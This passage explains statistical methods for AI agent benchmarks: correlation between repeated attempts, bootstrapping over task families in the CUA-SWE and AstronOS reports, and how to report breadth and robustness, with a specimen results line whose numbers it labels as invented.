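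METR typically runs each model eight times per task. In 83% of cases, a model's attempts at a task all succeeded or all failed, compared with the roughly 60% expected if attempts were independent and task length determined the chance of success. Further attempts at the same task therefore add little to an overall estimate. They may still be worth running, because a new task can require hours of paid work from several engineers. If the correlation between attempts were 0.8 and a new task cost 256 times as much as an attempt, the budget formula would give eight attempts per task.

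The weights matter more in Zhao's reanalysis, which examines whether an agent's risk of failure rises or falls as a task goes on. Zhao estimates a number that is below 1 if the risk rises. With square-root weights, the 95% range for this number was entirely below 1 for nine of the ten leading models in Time Horizon 1.1. With equal weights, it was entirely below 1 for six. When Zhao kept only the tasks that people had completed under timed conditions, it was entirely below 1 for none, so the selection of tasks again had a larger effect than the weights.

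### Two reports from 2026

In *CUA-SWE*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested agents that repair software while watching it run. Their 36 website tasks fall into nine families, and their 29 game tasks come from 12 games. Some tasks are deliberate variants of others, with one requirement made harder. To compare models, they resampled the tasks 20,000 times, then did the same with whole families. Each draw kept all the models' results on a task together, so differences in difficulty between tasks largely cancelled out.

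| GPT-6 Astra's lead over GPT-5.6 Sol | Lead (points) | 95% range by task | 95% range by family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Websites, average of three attempts | 14.8 | 3.7 to 25.9 | −1.3 to 33.3 |
| Games, solved at least once in three attempts | 31.0 | 13.8 to 48.3 | 11.5 to 50.0 |

The lead on games holds with either range. Astra's lead on websites is clear for these task families but might not hold with a different mix. For websites, the family range is 1.56 times as wide as the task range, which implies a design effect of about 2.4. The 36 tasks therefore give about as much information for this comparison as 15 unrelated ones. Even the wider range may be too narrow, because nine families are few for a bootstrap. Publishing both ranges lets readers use the one that fits their question.

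Resampling families does not help when there are only two templates. In *AstronOS*, Nie, Zheng and colleagues (2026) studied ways of passing an unfinished plan from one language model session to the next. They work at iFLYTEK, which built the AstronOS system they tested. They generated five planning tasks from each of two templates and ran every method three times per task. AstronOS succeeded in 28 of 30 runs, and a simpler method, in which the model reread the original material, succeeded in 15. Resampling the ten tasks gave a range of 10 to 77 percentage points for the difference in success rate.

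The results by template explain why that range is so wide:

| Template | AstronOS | Rereading |
|---|---|---|
| All material at once | 14 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
| Material in three stages | 14 of 15 | 0 of 15 |

The whole advantage comes from the second template, so the resampled difference depends mostly on how many of the ten draws use it. A bootstrap over the two templates could only produce a difference of −7, 43 or 93 points. Nie and colleagues say that their ranges don't quantify uncertainty over task families and that ten tasks can't support a general claim of significance. They report each template separately and limit their conclusion to this kind of staged task.

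### A specimen results line

A report on generated variants needs to give the number of templates, variants per template and runs per variant, because very different tests can have the same total. It also needs to give ρ and the population that the templates represent. If the model never succeeded, the report should replace the usual range with an upper limit for a stated ρ, as Kaur recommends.

Breadth and robustness need separate figures. A simple measure of breadth is the number of templates on which the model succeeds at least half the time. Robustness is its success rate on those templates. The tester should use half of each template's variants to decide which templates qualify and the other half to measure robustness. Otherwise, templates that qualified by luck will inflate the robustness figure. Because several templates may need the same method, the report should also count methods.

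With invented numbers, the result might read:

> **Model X solved 62% of attempts** (95% range 52–72%, from resampling templates). The test had 40 equally weighted templates, with 12 variants of each and 2 runs per variant, for 960 attempts. Results on variants of the same template had a correlation of 0.4, so the test was equivalent to about 90 unrelated tasks. The templates are a random sample from the target population, the 600 spreadsheet tasks in a published catalogue. To measure breadth, we counted the templates on which the model solved at least half of its attempts. There were 26 of these out of 40 (65%, 95% range about 50–80%), covering 13 of the 18 solution methods in the test. To measure robustness, we tested the model on held-out variants of those 26 templates, and it solved 80% of attempts.
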